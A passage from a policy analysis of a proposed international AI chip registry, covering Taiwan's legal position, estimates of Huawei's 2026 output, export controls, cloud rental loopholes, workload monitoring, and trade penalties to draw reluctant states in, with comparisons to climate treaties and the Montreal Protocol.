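Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it, and only about a dozen states recognise it as a country. It has no seat at the United Nations, so it probably could not sign a chip agreement that China had joined.

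Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan handle chips as it handles nuclear material. The government in Taipei signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as adhering to the treaty without having signed. The seat passed to Beijing in 1971, and Beijing regards the ratification as void. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors have kept visiting. For chips, Scher and colleagues suggest formal arrangements, declarations or both, in which Taiwan would accept the agreement's principles and open its sites to routine or challenge inspections.

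The nuclear arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years, which is a good argument for copying it, but it depended on Taiwan's need for American protection as well as on inspections. Taiwan did secret weapons research while the inspectors were visiting. American pressure curbed the work in the late 1970s and ended it in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States.

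A chip version would be harder to agree on because China would help to run it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto the inspectorate's decisions and any transfer of chip-making equipment. If Taiwan were treated like a member, Beijing could block every new machine TSMC wanted to install. Being treated as an outsider would be worse for Taiwan, since sales of equipment to "entities outside a Party State" face a presumption of denial. Taiwan would need its own terms on equipment, and probably a guarantee that no Chinese official would inspect TSMC's production lines, where the trade secrets are.

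The draft makes each member responsible for chips within its jurisdiction, which China could say includes Taiwan. Taipei would refuse any arrangement that implied Chinese jurisdiction. Taiwan's membership in the World Trade Organization may be a better precedent for chips than the NPT. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", a label that describes who controls the border without settling who has sovereignty over Taiwan. A registry mostly needs somebody to report what leaves the factories and crosses the border, so the same label might work.

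Even a cooperative Taiwan would need close monitoring. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around American controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of advanced wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. A registry that began with finished chips would have missed them, because Huawei had the dies packaged elsewhere. The MIRI draft rightly starts monitoring at fabrication, and it also covers memory.

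### China's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The last column of the table breaks down the 880,000 by chip, counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
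| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of the computing capacity therefore depends on foreign memory. Most of that memory came from a stockpile of about 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms built up in late 2024, just before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. (Any government negotiating a chip agreement in public should expect the same rush to buy, and a treaty would take longer to negotiate than an export rule.)

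The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, writes that no Chinese maker has HBM in volume yet, which casts doubt on the 240,000 chips that are supposed to use it. Without them the total would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported an earlier Huawei plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, which is only 800,000 chips at two dies each. But Huawei is not the only producer. Epoch AI assumes that it makes about 80 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, which would put the national total near 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports one competitor's goal, which Cambricon may not meet.

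Making logic dies seems to be less of a problem than obtaining memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's main foundry, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. SMIC is slower and more wasteful than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate of eight months from starting a wafer to a finished Ascend chip, against about three for a similar process at TSMC. Even so, SMIC's logic capacity means that a large new supply of memory could raise Chinese output quickly.

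A 4 per cent share is small in the race between American and Chinese companies but enormous for a registry. The loosest limit discussed earlier, a ban on training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, would tolerate a leak of about 3,200 chips a year, and Huawei's output is about 275 times that. One per cent of that output, 8,800 H100-equivalents, could in theory reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft in 1.3 days.

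Real training on these chips would be slower. Half of them are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for one stage of running finished models, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia. But even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the 8,800 H100-equivalents would need only about two weeks.

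### An agreement with China and one without

If China and the United States both join, the remaining producers are states that depend heavily on trade with one or both. MIRI argues that with China, the United States and their close allies inside, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right for at least the next decade. P would then be close to zero, and the main worry would be Chinese or American cheating, which inspectors could look for. Inspectors would have to start inside the factories because, with an eight-month production cycle, chips China began before joining would still be coming off the lines well into the agreement's first year.

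The United States and China would not be enough alone as founding members. Scher and colleagues expect that if both halted development, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They rely on denying chips to the rest of the world to prevent that.

If China stays out, the agreement's remaining value depends on its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement meant to stop dangerous training everywhere would therefore fail, however well the allies kept their own records. Belfield's allied scheme only sets safety standards for its members' developers, so it could survive China's absence as long as the allies kept their lead in chips. Their 25-fold advantage in output makes that a reasonable expectation. The allies would also know where their own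 chips were, which they do not know now.

If China stayed outside the registry, registry members would still face a rival supplier in Huawei. Malaysia is seriously considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million government project, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle (*Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). A fuller Ukrainian version says that Malaysia would be the first government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, and that Huawei is also competing to build a data centre for Egypt's government (Сизов, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, 2026). As of September, Malaysia had not announced a decision (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026). Huawei's cloud chief says the company is also considering deploying its chips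 in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

For now Huawei has few chips to spare. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C, the model Malaysia is considering, had sold out in China by late August. The Chinese government might still prefer to export a few thousand chips to friendly countries rather than sell them at home, much as it kept supplying reactors to Pakistan. That many chips would not affect China's AI industry but would be enough to undermine a registry in a small country.

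### Levers on an outside producer

Members can refuse an outside producer the machines and parts it needs. How well this works depends on the law of the country that makes the equipment, and American law reaches furthest. The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese foundry that uses an American etching machine to make an AI chip for a Chinese designer needs a US licence, even if the chip never enters the United States and no American company takes part in the sale. If the foundry ships without one, the US government can fine it or cut it off from American machines, software and spare parts.

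The US government has widened the rule several times. According to CSIS, a version from December 2024 covers some foreign chip-making equipment containing any American-origin integrated circuit, and counts chips made with American machines as American, which in effect includes almost every chip in the world. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing chips. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips from designers without US approval are meant for data centres, and the new rule addresses cases like Sophgo by narrowing the ways they can show otherwise.

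This gives the United States a partial way to deal with a holdout such as Taiwan or South Korea. It could make registration a condition of the licence, so that a chip made in an outside state with American machines would enter the registry anyway. The same applies to chips made with ASML's machines, which contain American components. But this approach would depend on one government's regulations, which a later administration could drop, as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

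America's allies have weaker export control powers than the United States. CSIS found that none of them has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The European Union cannot itself require controls on semiconductor technology, but member states can act alone on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for lithography and other equipment. Japan used a trade law from 1949 to require licences for 23 types of equipment. Its list of restricted foreign buyers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. The EU has no such list and has to use sanctions instead. Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists needs the consent of every participant, including Russia, and can take up to three years.

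CSIS argues that a lack of legal powers only partly explains the gap in allied controls, since allied governments have often been unwilling to use the powers they have or unable to enforce them. China has threatened countries that join the controls. An agreement would require each member to write the same controls into its own law, which could give allies a legal basis they now lack, but it could not make them willing to use it.

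China has been building its own economic security powers, including at least five laws since 2020 and controls that can apply outside its borders. It could use these powers against outside producers if it were a founding member, or against members if it stayed out.

### How long the levers last

The levers should keep working for a long time against any producer except China. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea each do a few production steps well and buy the rest, and developing the missing steps themselves would probably take them more than a decade. They are also the states most likely to join the agreement.

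The levers against China weaken at different speeds, and the memory lever weakens first. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. That year, Nvidia would still have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic suppliers could provide, down from 73 times in 2026. After that, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes a larger constraint than memory.

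Lithography is a longer-lasting constraint. Epoch AI expects SMIC not to get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, because it cannot buy ASML's best machines and China probably will not have its own until after 2030. Huawei plans to get round this by stacking logic dies, in phone chips from 2026 and in AI chips from 2030. US export controls do not cover most of the machines used for this kind of stacking. Members of the agreement could still refuse to sell them, but Chinese buyers appear to be stocking up. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Naura, a Chinese company, showed a competing machine in March 2026.

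In an optimistic scenario for China, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, though still far behind Nvidia. The levers can delay that growth by some years, which may matter a great deal to a government trying to keep a lead. But they cannot bring China's untracked output close to the level a registry could tolerate, because it is already hundreds of times too high.

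Using the levers also speeds up the search for replacements. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that a brokerage found leading Chinese AI developers plan to adopt domestic chips faster after the November restrictions. The article also says investors expect that Huawei, which can now make tens of thousands of its newest chips a month, could pass 100,000 a month and perhaps reach several times that number. Epoch AI's 2026 figures already imply an average of about 90,000 a month, so reaching 100,000 would be only a small gain. China had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal well before the 2022 controls and would probably have pursued it without them, though with less urgency among companies that preferred Nvidia.

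## Renting computing power across the registry's border

A state that can neither buy nor make AI chips can still rent them remotely. The customer reserves chips in somebody else's data centre, sends its code and data over a network, and downloads the results. Because the chips stay where they are, a registry could have the right serial number, owner and building for every one of them and still have no entry for the customer, who may be in another country or using another company to hide its identity.

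Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad on a large scale. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their branches elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a branch in Indonesia that could not buy the chips could rent them from an Indonesian company that had bought them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in this way. The Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Nvidia's published speeds give a B200 a TPP of about 36,000, so the deal covered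 about 34,000 H100-equivalents. Tan notes that these rentals were legal and did not have to be hidden.

The leak model used earlier does not include renting. Its careful buyer receives 10,000 chips each year and diverts none of them. If that buyer rented 100 of the chips to a covert programme for a year, the programme would have enough computing for three training runs at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft.

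### Renting from a member and renting from a non-member

How much renting matters to a registry depends on where the chips are. If a university in a non-member state rents 200 H100s from a cloud company in a member state, the cluster is well above the threshold of 16, so under the draft by Scher and colleagues it is in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. MIRI published an earlier, annotated version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to its leaders' book. That version lets only members own and operate AI chips, but its notes explain that non-members could still use monitored chips in member states over a network. Its *Article IV* lets inspectors ask for copies of a model during a declared training run and order a pause if the model looks dangerous, and they could do this wherever the customer was.

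According to the notes, members could go further and ban non-members from renting chips, or from using AI models through APIs, which let one program send requests to a model running elsewhere. An API ban seems harder to justify, because an API customer can do only what the provider's interface allows, while someone renting chips can run any program on them.

A covert programme in a member state could rent computing power from a data centre in a non-member. Inspectors visiting the member's declared sites would find that every rack matched the list, and there would be no hidden building to find. The programme would also avoid the slow work of collecting smuggled chips. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost around $840,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A data centre with 10,000 chips could finish it in little more than a day. Members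 would probably know where such a data centre was, since intelligence agencies are likely to know of the large ones already, according to the notes to *Article V*, but members would have no right to enter and check what it was doing.

Most of the evidence of a rental would be in the member state, where someone signs a contract, pays the bills and employs the engineers. MIRI's *Article X* protects whistleblowers, including contractors and suppliers, who report planned violations. Network traffic may help less, because the weights of a model like DeepSeek-V3 take up less than a terabyte and a courier could bring them home on a portable drive.

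A government might hesitate to put its most secret project on foreign machines, since whoever controls the servers could copy the model. A private developer trying to escape a limit at home would probably worry less. Member states could make it a crime for their companies to rent abroad for forbidden work, but such a law wouldn't help when the customer was the government itself.

### The American rule of November 2026

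The US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which also extended chip licensing to five more countries, narrows that position. It puts a condition on the supply of the chips but does not treat each rental as an export.

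Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

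"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s or 330 B200s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to stop these companies from using American chips to train advanced models. On the assumptions used earlier, 758 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five months for 10<sup>25</sup> and more than four years for 10<sup>26</sup>. The 12 million TPP threshold may suit a government trying to keep a rival from the frontier, but it is 47 times the size at which a cluster starts to count under MIRI's draft.

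The threshold also measures speed, regardless of how long the customer rents the chips. A customer that rented 750 H100s for three years would stay under it and use 2,250 chip-years, about 70 per cent of what a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs.

The rule counts "linked data centers" together, because operators could otherwise get round a limit on single sites by spreading a customer's work over several. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. The table applies the provisions to invented cases. The foreign sites are all in Japan, because in the five newly listed countries an exporter would generally need a licence for any advanced chips, however few of them Chinese customers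 rented.

| What Chinese-headquartered customers rent | Total performance | Licence needed to supply the chips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| 500 H100s at each of two networked sites | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| 500 H100s at each of two sites with no link | 7.9 million TPP each | Apparently not |
| 2,000 H100s used only to recommend products in online shops | 31.7 million TPP | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
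| 5,000 H100s in the United States | 79.2 million TPP | No, because nobody exports the chips |

The last case is a large gap. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States instead. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed, would let the bureau directly regulate foreigners' remote use of American technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

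The rule follows chips after their first sale. If a Malaysian company buys servers for local customers and two years later starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the change of use needs a separate licence. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A registry would make this far easier to enforce, because officials could see who held the chips.

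Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The main penalty therefore appears to be losing access to new chips, which is a more serious threat to a company that wants to grow than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

### How cloud providers have responded

The immediate effect was a freeze on some shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro have told buyers there that Nvidia will not let their orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. All four are among the five countries with the new licence requirement, so it is hard to say how much of the freeze is due to the rental provisions.

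The clearest rental case is Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal. An executive at another provider complained of "no guidance on execution" and said nobody knew how to apply for the licence while the 90 days ran down.

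It is also unclear whether the bureau will count each customer separately. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold on computing supplied to "companies", while the Wiley alert refers to computing supplied to "an entity". If the bureau counts customers separately, ten Chinese companies could rent 700 H100s each in the same building without triggering the rule. Providers also need to know how closely two sites must be linked to count as one, and what happens to existing contracts, some of which Tan says run for five to seven years. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, less than a month before the 90 days end.

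### What the checks would have to show

For rented computing to be safe under a registry, members would need to know who was using the chips, how much computing power each user had in total and whether the work was forbidden. They know little of this now. According to CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (June 2026), cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The US rule on selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly requires the buyer to screen its remote users.

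Identity checks are easy to defeat. Tan's examples are shell companies that hide the real owner, virtual private networks that disguise the user's location, and work split between data centres. There may also be several businesses between the chips and the user. One company may own the building, another the servers, and a third may resell time on them to a customer who resells it again. The check has to identify the last renter, but usually only the reseller deals with that renter.

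A developer could also evade a check on total usage by splitting a run among providers. If 20 providers shared the 280,000 chip-hours for a run at MIRI's limit, each would see a customer renting about 58 H100s for ten days, which looks like ordinary business. Even if every provider reported its customers' usage to the registry, officials could add up the 20 accounts only if they knew that the accounts belonged to the same developer.

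Inspectors would have to rely mainly on monitoring workloads. Training a large model usually keeps many chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while running a finished model for the public involves small, separate tasks whose number rises and falls during the day. Inspectors could often distinguish the two by their power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. Newer methods make this harder, because much of a model's later training consists of running it and scoring its answers, and distributed training now needs less traffic between sites.

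The American exemption for recommender systems already raises this problem. ByteDance needs computing power for TikTok's recommendations, and according to Tan it also uses Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train language models. Nobody can tell from a contract whether a rack of servers is running recommendations or training a language model. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although Tan says they have the technical ability to do so.

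### Whether non-members should be allowed to rent

If members had monitoring that worked, renting to a non-member would be safer than selling to it. A sold chip lasts for years, and a seller who becomes suspicious has little recourse. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip the same day, leaving the customer with only what it has already downloaded. Renting also keeps the chip in the registry while still giving hospitals and universities in non-member countries the computing power they need.

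Customers with something to hide might also avoid renting supervised chips. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably preferred data centres in third countries to American ones because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. If that is right, supervised chips would attract mostly harmless customers while dangerous ones went elsewhere. Renting out supervised chips would then improve safety only if unsupervised alternatives were scarce.

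A non-member could move its ordinary work to the supervised chips and use its own for a forbidden training run, as it could with chips sold to inspected sites. It could also train a permitted model under supervision, download the weights and continue training at home on a few unregistered chips. Members could prevent this by requiring the weights to stay on their servers, but the customer would then have something closer to API access than to rented chips.

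Some states would not want to rent computing power abroad. A government that wants chips for defence work or medical records may refuse to rely on ones in a country that can switch them off, and could turn to Huawei instead. Providers are also poor supervisors of their own customers, because a company with a billion-dollar contract has good reason not to ask what the customer is doing. Inspectors the provider doesn't pay would therefore have to do the monitoring.

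A complete ban on renting to non-members seems justified only if workload monitoring fails, or if the training limit is so low that monitors cannot reliably spot a run that reaches it. Members could more easily defend forbidding their own companies to rent from data centres in non-members unless inspectors had access to them. If the United States and China had both joined, about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power would be inside the registry, so honest customers would have plenty of other places to rent, though perhaps at a higher price.

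## Getting reluctant states to join

If the reluctant states joined, members would have far less to police in chip sales and rentals, but nobody can force a state to sign. Governments that fear advanced AI may join for their own protection. The rest will weigh the benefits of membership against the drawbacks.

### What a government would compare

The main benefit of joining is access to chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chip sales to members have a presumption of approval. Belfield points out that each new generation of chips makes the last uncompetitive, so a buyer can't rely on a stockpile for long and needs to stay a member after signing. MIRI would also let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. It would have members ban imports of AI services from non-members, which makes access to members' markets another benefit.

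In return, a government has to find its clusters, admit inspectors, keep the register up to date and hold its developers to the training limit. It also has to agree to give up its large clusters if it withdraws. That condition protects the other members, but it probably makes a cautious government slower to sign.

A state that stays out of the registry keeps its secrets and its freedom to train AI models. Its traders can earn fees from re-exporting chips, its data centres can host customers who don't want supervision, and it can buy any chips Huawei can spare.

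Malaysia seems to have much more to lose from a cut in its chip supply than it could earn from smuggling. Data-centre projects there made up 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) of approved investment in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh. That was 43.9 per cent of the total, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021. The unexplained server trade from Malaysia to China came to $3.2 billion over two years, and Malaysian middlemen would have kept only part of that.

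States that host data centres for foreign customers are harder to persuade. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and Malaysian rules do not require operators to say who their end users are. If Malaysia joined a registry without China, and members then banned rentals to non-members, it could lose those customers. If China joined too, Malaysia could keep them.

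Staying out of a registry would no longer give Malaysia unrestricted access to advanced chips. Since November 2026 American exporters have generally needed a licence to send them there, and lenders have become nervous. An investment banker told Teoh that no lender will finance a company once the United States has opened an investigation into it. A registry could give lenders a reliable record of where a company's chips are. It could also replace case-by-case licensing with a presumption of approval, provided Washington stopped requiring its own licences for members, which it might not do.

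The people who gain from staying out may also be better organised than those who would gain from joining. Re-export fees go to a few traders, who have a strong reason to lobby, while the benefits of membership are spread over the whole economy. MIRI expects companies in non-member states to resist joining, partly because they could make large profits from more advanced AI. It thinks the reluctance could spread, since more careful companies elsewhere would not want to follow stricter rules than their competitors.

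### A hub that waits for its trading partners

The value of membership also depends on who else has joined. Suppose a small trading state earns $200 million a year by buying AI servers from foreign suppliers and selling them to foreign customers. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Once the agreement begins, members and outsiders stop trading chips with each other. Let s be the share of the state's suppliers that are in member states, and c the share of its customers that are. Suppose also that each supplier's servers go to the same mix of customers.

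As a member, the hub keeps the trade in which both sides are members, and pays $20 million a year for inspections. As an outsider, it keeps the trade in which neither side is a member, and earns $60 million from re-exporting smuggled chips. In millions of dollars,

income as a member = 200 × s × c − 20

income as an outsider = 200 × (1 − s) × (1 − c) + 60

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 200 × (s + c − 1) − 80, so the hub gains by joining only if s + c is greater than 1.4.

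| Suppliers in member states | Customers in member states | Income as a member | Income as an outsider | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | $30 million | $110 million | Stays out |
| 90% | 30% | $34 million | $74 million | Stays out |
| 90% | 50% | $70 million | $70 million | Undecided |
| 90% | 70% | $106 million | $66 million | Joins |
| 100% | 100% | $180 million | $60 million | Joins |

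Because few countries make chips, a handful of signatures could raise s to 90 per cent almost at once. That would not be enough by itself, as the second row shows. A hub that sold half its servers to Chinese customers would still be undecided even if all its other customers had joined.

Members can lower the hub's threshold. If they paid for the inspections and offered shared computing worth $20 million a year, s + c would need to exceed only 1.2. Better enforcement that cut the hub's re-export income from $60 million to $20 million would have the same effect. But refusing chips to outsiders also raises the price smugglers can charge. If the hub's re-export income doubled as a result, the threshold would rise to 1.7. The last few hubs could therefore be the hardest to win over, because they would have the smuggling business to themselves.

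Hubs may also wait for each other. Suppose two identical hubs each provide 10 per cent of the other's customers, and registry members already include 90 per cent of each hub's suppliers and 45 per cent of its customers. Each hub earns $71 million if both stay out and $79 million if both join, but a hub that joined alone would earn only $61 million, so neither wants to go first. A promise that binds each hub only when the other signs would solve this.

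### Trade penalties in theory

Economists have studied the same problem in climate treaties, where each country would like the others to cut emissions. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and change their behaviour substantially, all at the same time. Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. For example, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, drew in China and India by requiring no cuts from them, and Russia by giving it more emission rights than it needed.

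Kyoto also had a weak penalty for members that missed their targets. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could bargain for a looser target in that period, so the penalty depended on its consent. Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute over American steel tariffs. In 2003 the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before they took effect.

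He adds that any penalty for staying out must also apply to members that cheat, since otherwise countries would join to escape it. If a chip agreement imposed trade penalties only on outsiders, a state could sign, import chips as a member and then hide some of them without facing those penalties.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, explains why voluntary coalitions stay small. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by its own share of world output. With ten equal countries, each sets its price at 10 per cent of the efficient level. Two of them can do better by agreeing to count each other's damage. But members must do more as a coalition grows, so they are more tempted to leave and let the others carry on. The only stable coalitions have two or three members, and ten identical countries end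 up as five pairs, with carbon prices at a fifth of the efficient level.

Nordhaus's proposed remedy is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a tonne, and charge the same small tariff on everything they import from non-members, whether or not its production caused much pollution. He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. If the United States stayed outside while everyone else joined, a 2 per cent tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, compared with the $16 billion of damage its extra emissions would do to other countries. Without penalties, there was no stable coalition that cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. With a fairly low tariff, participation was high at carbon prices up to $50 a tonne.

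The tariff works partly because it benefits the countries that charge it. When a large group of buyers taxes imports, foreign sellers usually absorb some of the tax by lowering their prices, so the group gains at the outsiders' expense. Nordhaus contrasts this with sanctions that also hurt the country imposing them, such as European measures against Russian energy companies. Refusing to sell chips also hurts the countries that do it, because their producers lose sales, and governments may give it up when those losses grow. MIRI's import ban on AI services is closer to a tariff because it protects members' companies, though their customers would pay more.

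A chip agreement could use a tariff like Nordhaus's. If the hypothetical hub also exported $10 billion of other goods to members each year, a 2 per cent tariff on them would cost it up to $200 million, as much as its server trade earned before the agreement. That would outweigh any likely income from re-export. The tariff would break existing trade law. Nordhaus accepts that his own would too, and proposes that governments first amend the law and forbid retaliation. Barrett is more doubtful about blunt penalties, because they become less credible as they become more severe, and because countries that think the underlying agreement unfair may respond with a trade war.

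Two of Nordhaus's other recommendations suit chips less well. He would exempt poor countries from the obligations until they reached a middle income. A chip registry could not safely exempt a poor country with a busy port, so members would do better to pay its compliance costs. He also warns against dividing the gains by negotiation. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then overturn that deal by pairing with either of the others. This instability is a reason to offer every reluctant state the same published benefits. But a uniform offer generous enough for the last holdout would give the others more than they needed to join, and chip negotiators would probably make some private bargains anyway.

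In theory, trade penalties do not always work. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models an embargo on outsiders in a world with two different groups of countries. The embargo stabilised an otherwise unstable global agreement in some cases, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how different the groups were. This caveat applies strongly to chips, because governments differ greatly in how much AI they have and how much they fear it.

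### The Montreal Protocol

The best real example of a trade penalty is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans members from trading these chemicals, or products containing them such as old refrigerators, with non-members. Every member state of the United Nations has now joined. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough.

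The protocol also allows members to trade with a state that has not joined if they find that it complies in full and it has supplied the data to prove it. A chip agreement could use the same clause for Taiwan, which may be willing to comply but unable to sign.

The trade ban's contribution to the treaty's success is open to dispute. Barrett calls it the main incentive for joining and complying. He thinks the threat was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out, since the ban would stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. But he also lists other causes. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost fairly little. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the old one. Poor countries had looser limits at first, and from 1990 a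 fund financed by rich countries paid their costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

The ban alone does not easily explain the timing. It was in the 1987 text, but China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had pressed for financial help, and both joined after the fund had been agreed. The ban may still have mattered more to smaller countries that imported their CFCs and had little bargaining power. Most possible holdouts from a chip registry are closer to that position. Nobody can measure this effect directly, because countries that joined to avoid the ban would show no drop in trade.

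The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had also planned to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them. Experts found this unworkable, and the members dropped it. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would face much the same problem, because it would restrict goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. A customs officer inspecting a car part cannot tell whether its designer used a forbidden model. MIRI's ban is simpler to apply because it depends only on the country where a company developed its AI service, though companies could register elsewhere.

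### What is different about chips

Cutting off a country's supply of chips is a stronger threat than cutting off its supply of CFCs was. Many countries could make CFCs, so a country outside the CFC treaty that lost its imports might have built its own factory. A trading hub that lost its supply of advanced chips could only turn to smugglers or Huawei.

But AI chips have military and intelligence uses that refrigerants never had. A government that wants them for weapons research may refuse inspectors no matter how many chips it is offered, and China can make its own. AI chips also have no cheap substitute, so Nvidia would have no equivalent of the new refrigerants to sell, although an agreement that required more secure chips might create some replacement demand.

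The last few countries to join also matter more for chips than they did for CFCs. A small state that kept using CFCs would have added little to the damage, but a small trading hub could pass on chips from much larger countries. Trade penalties would therefore need to bring in nearly all the hubs, including those with the most to gain from staying out.

### When the agreement should take effect

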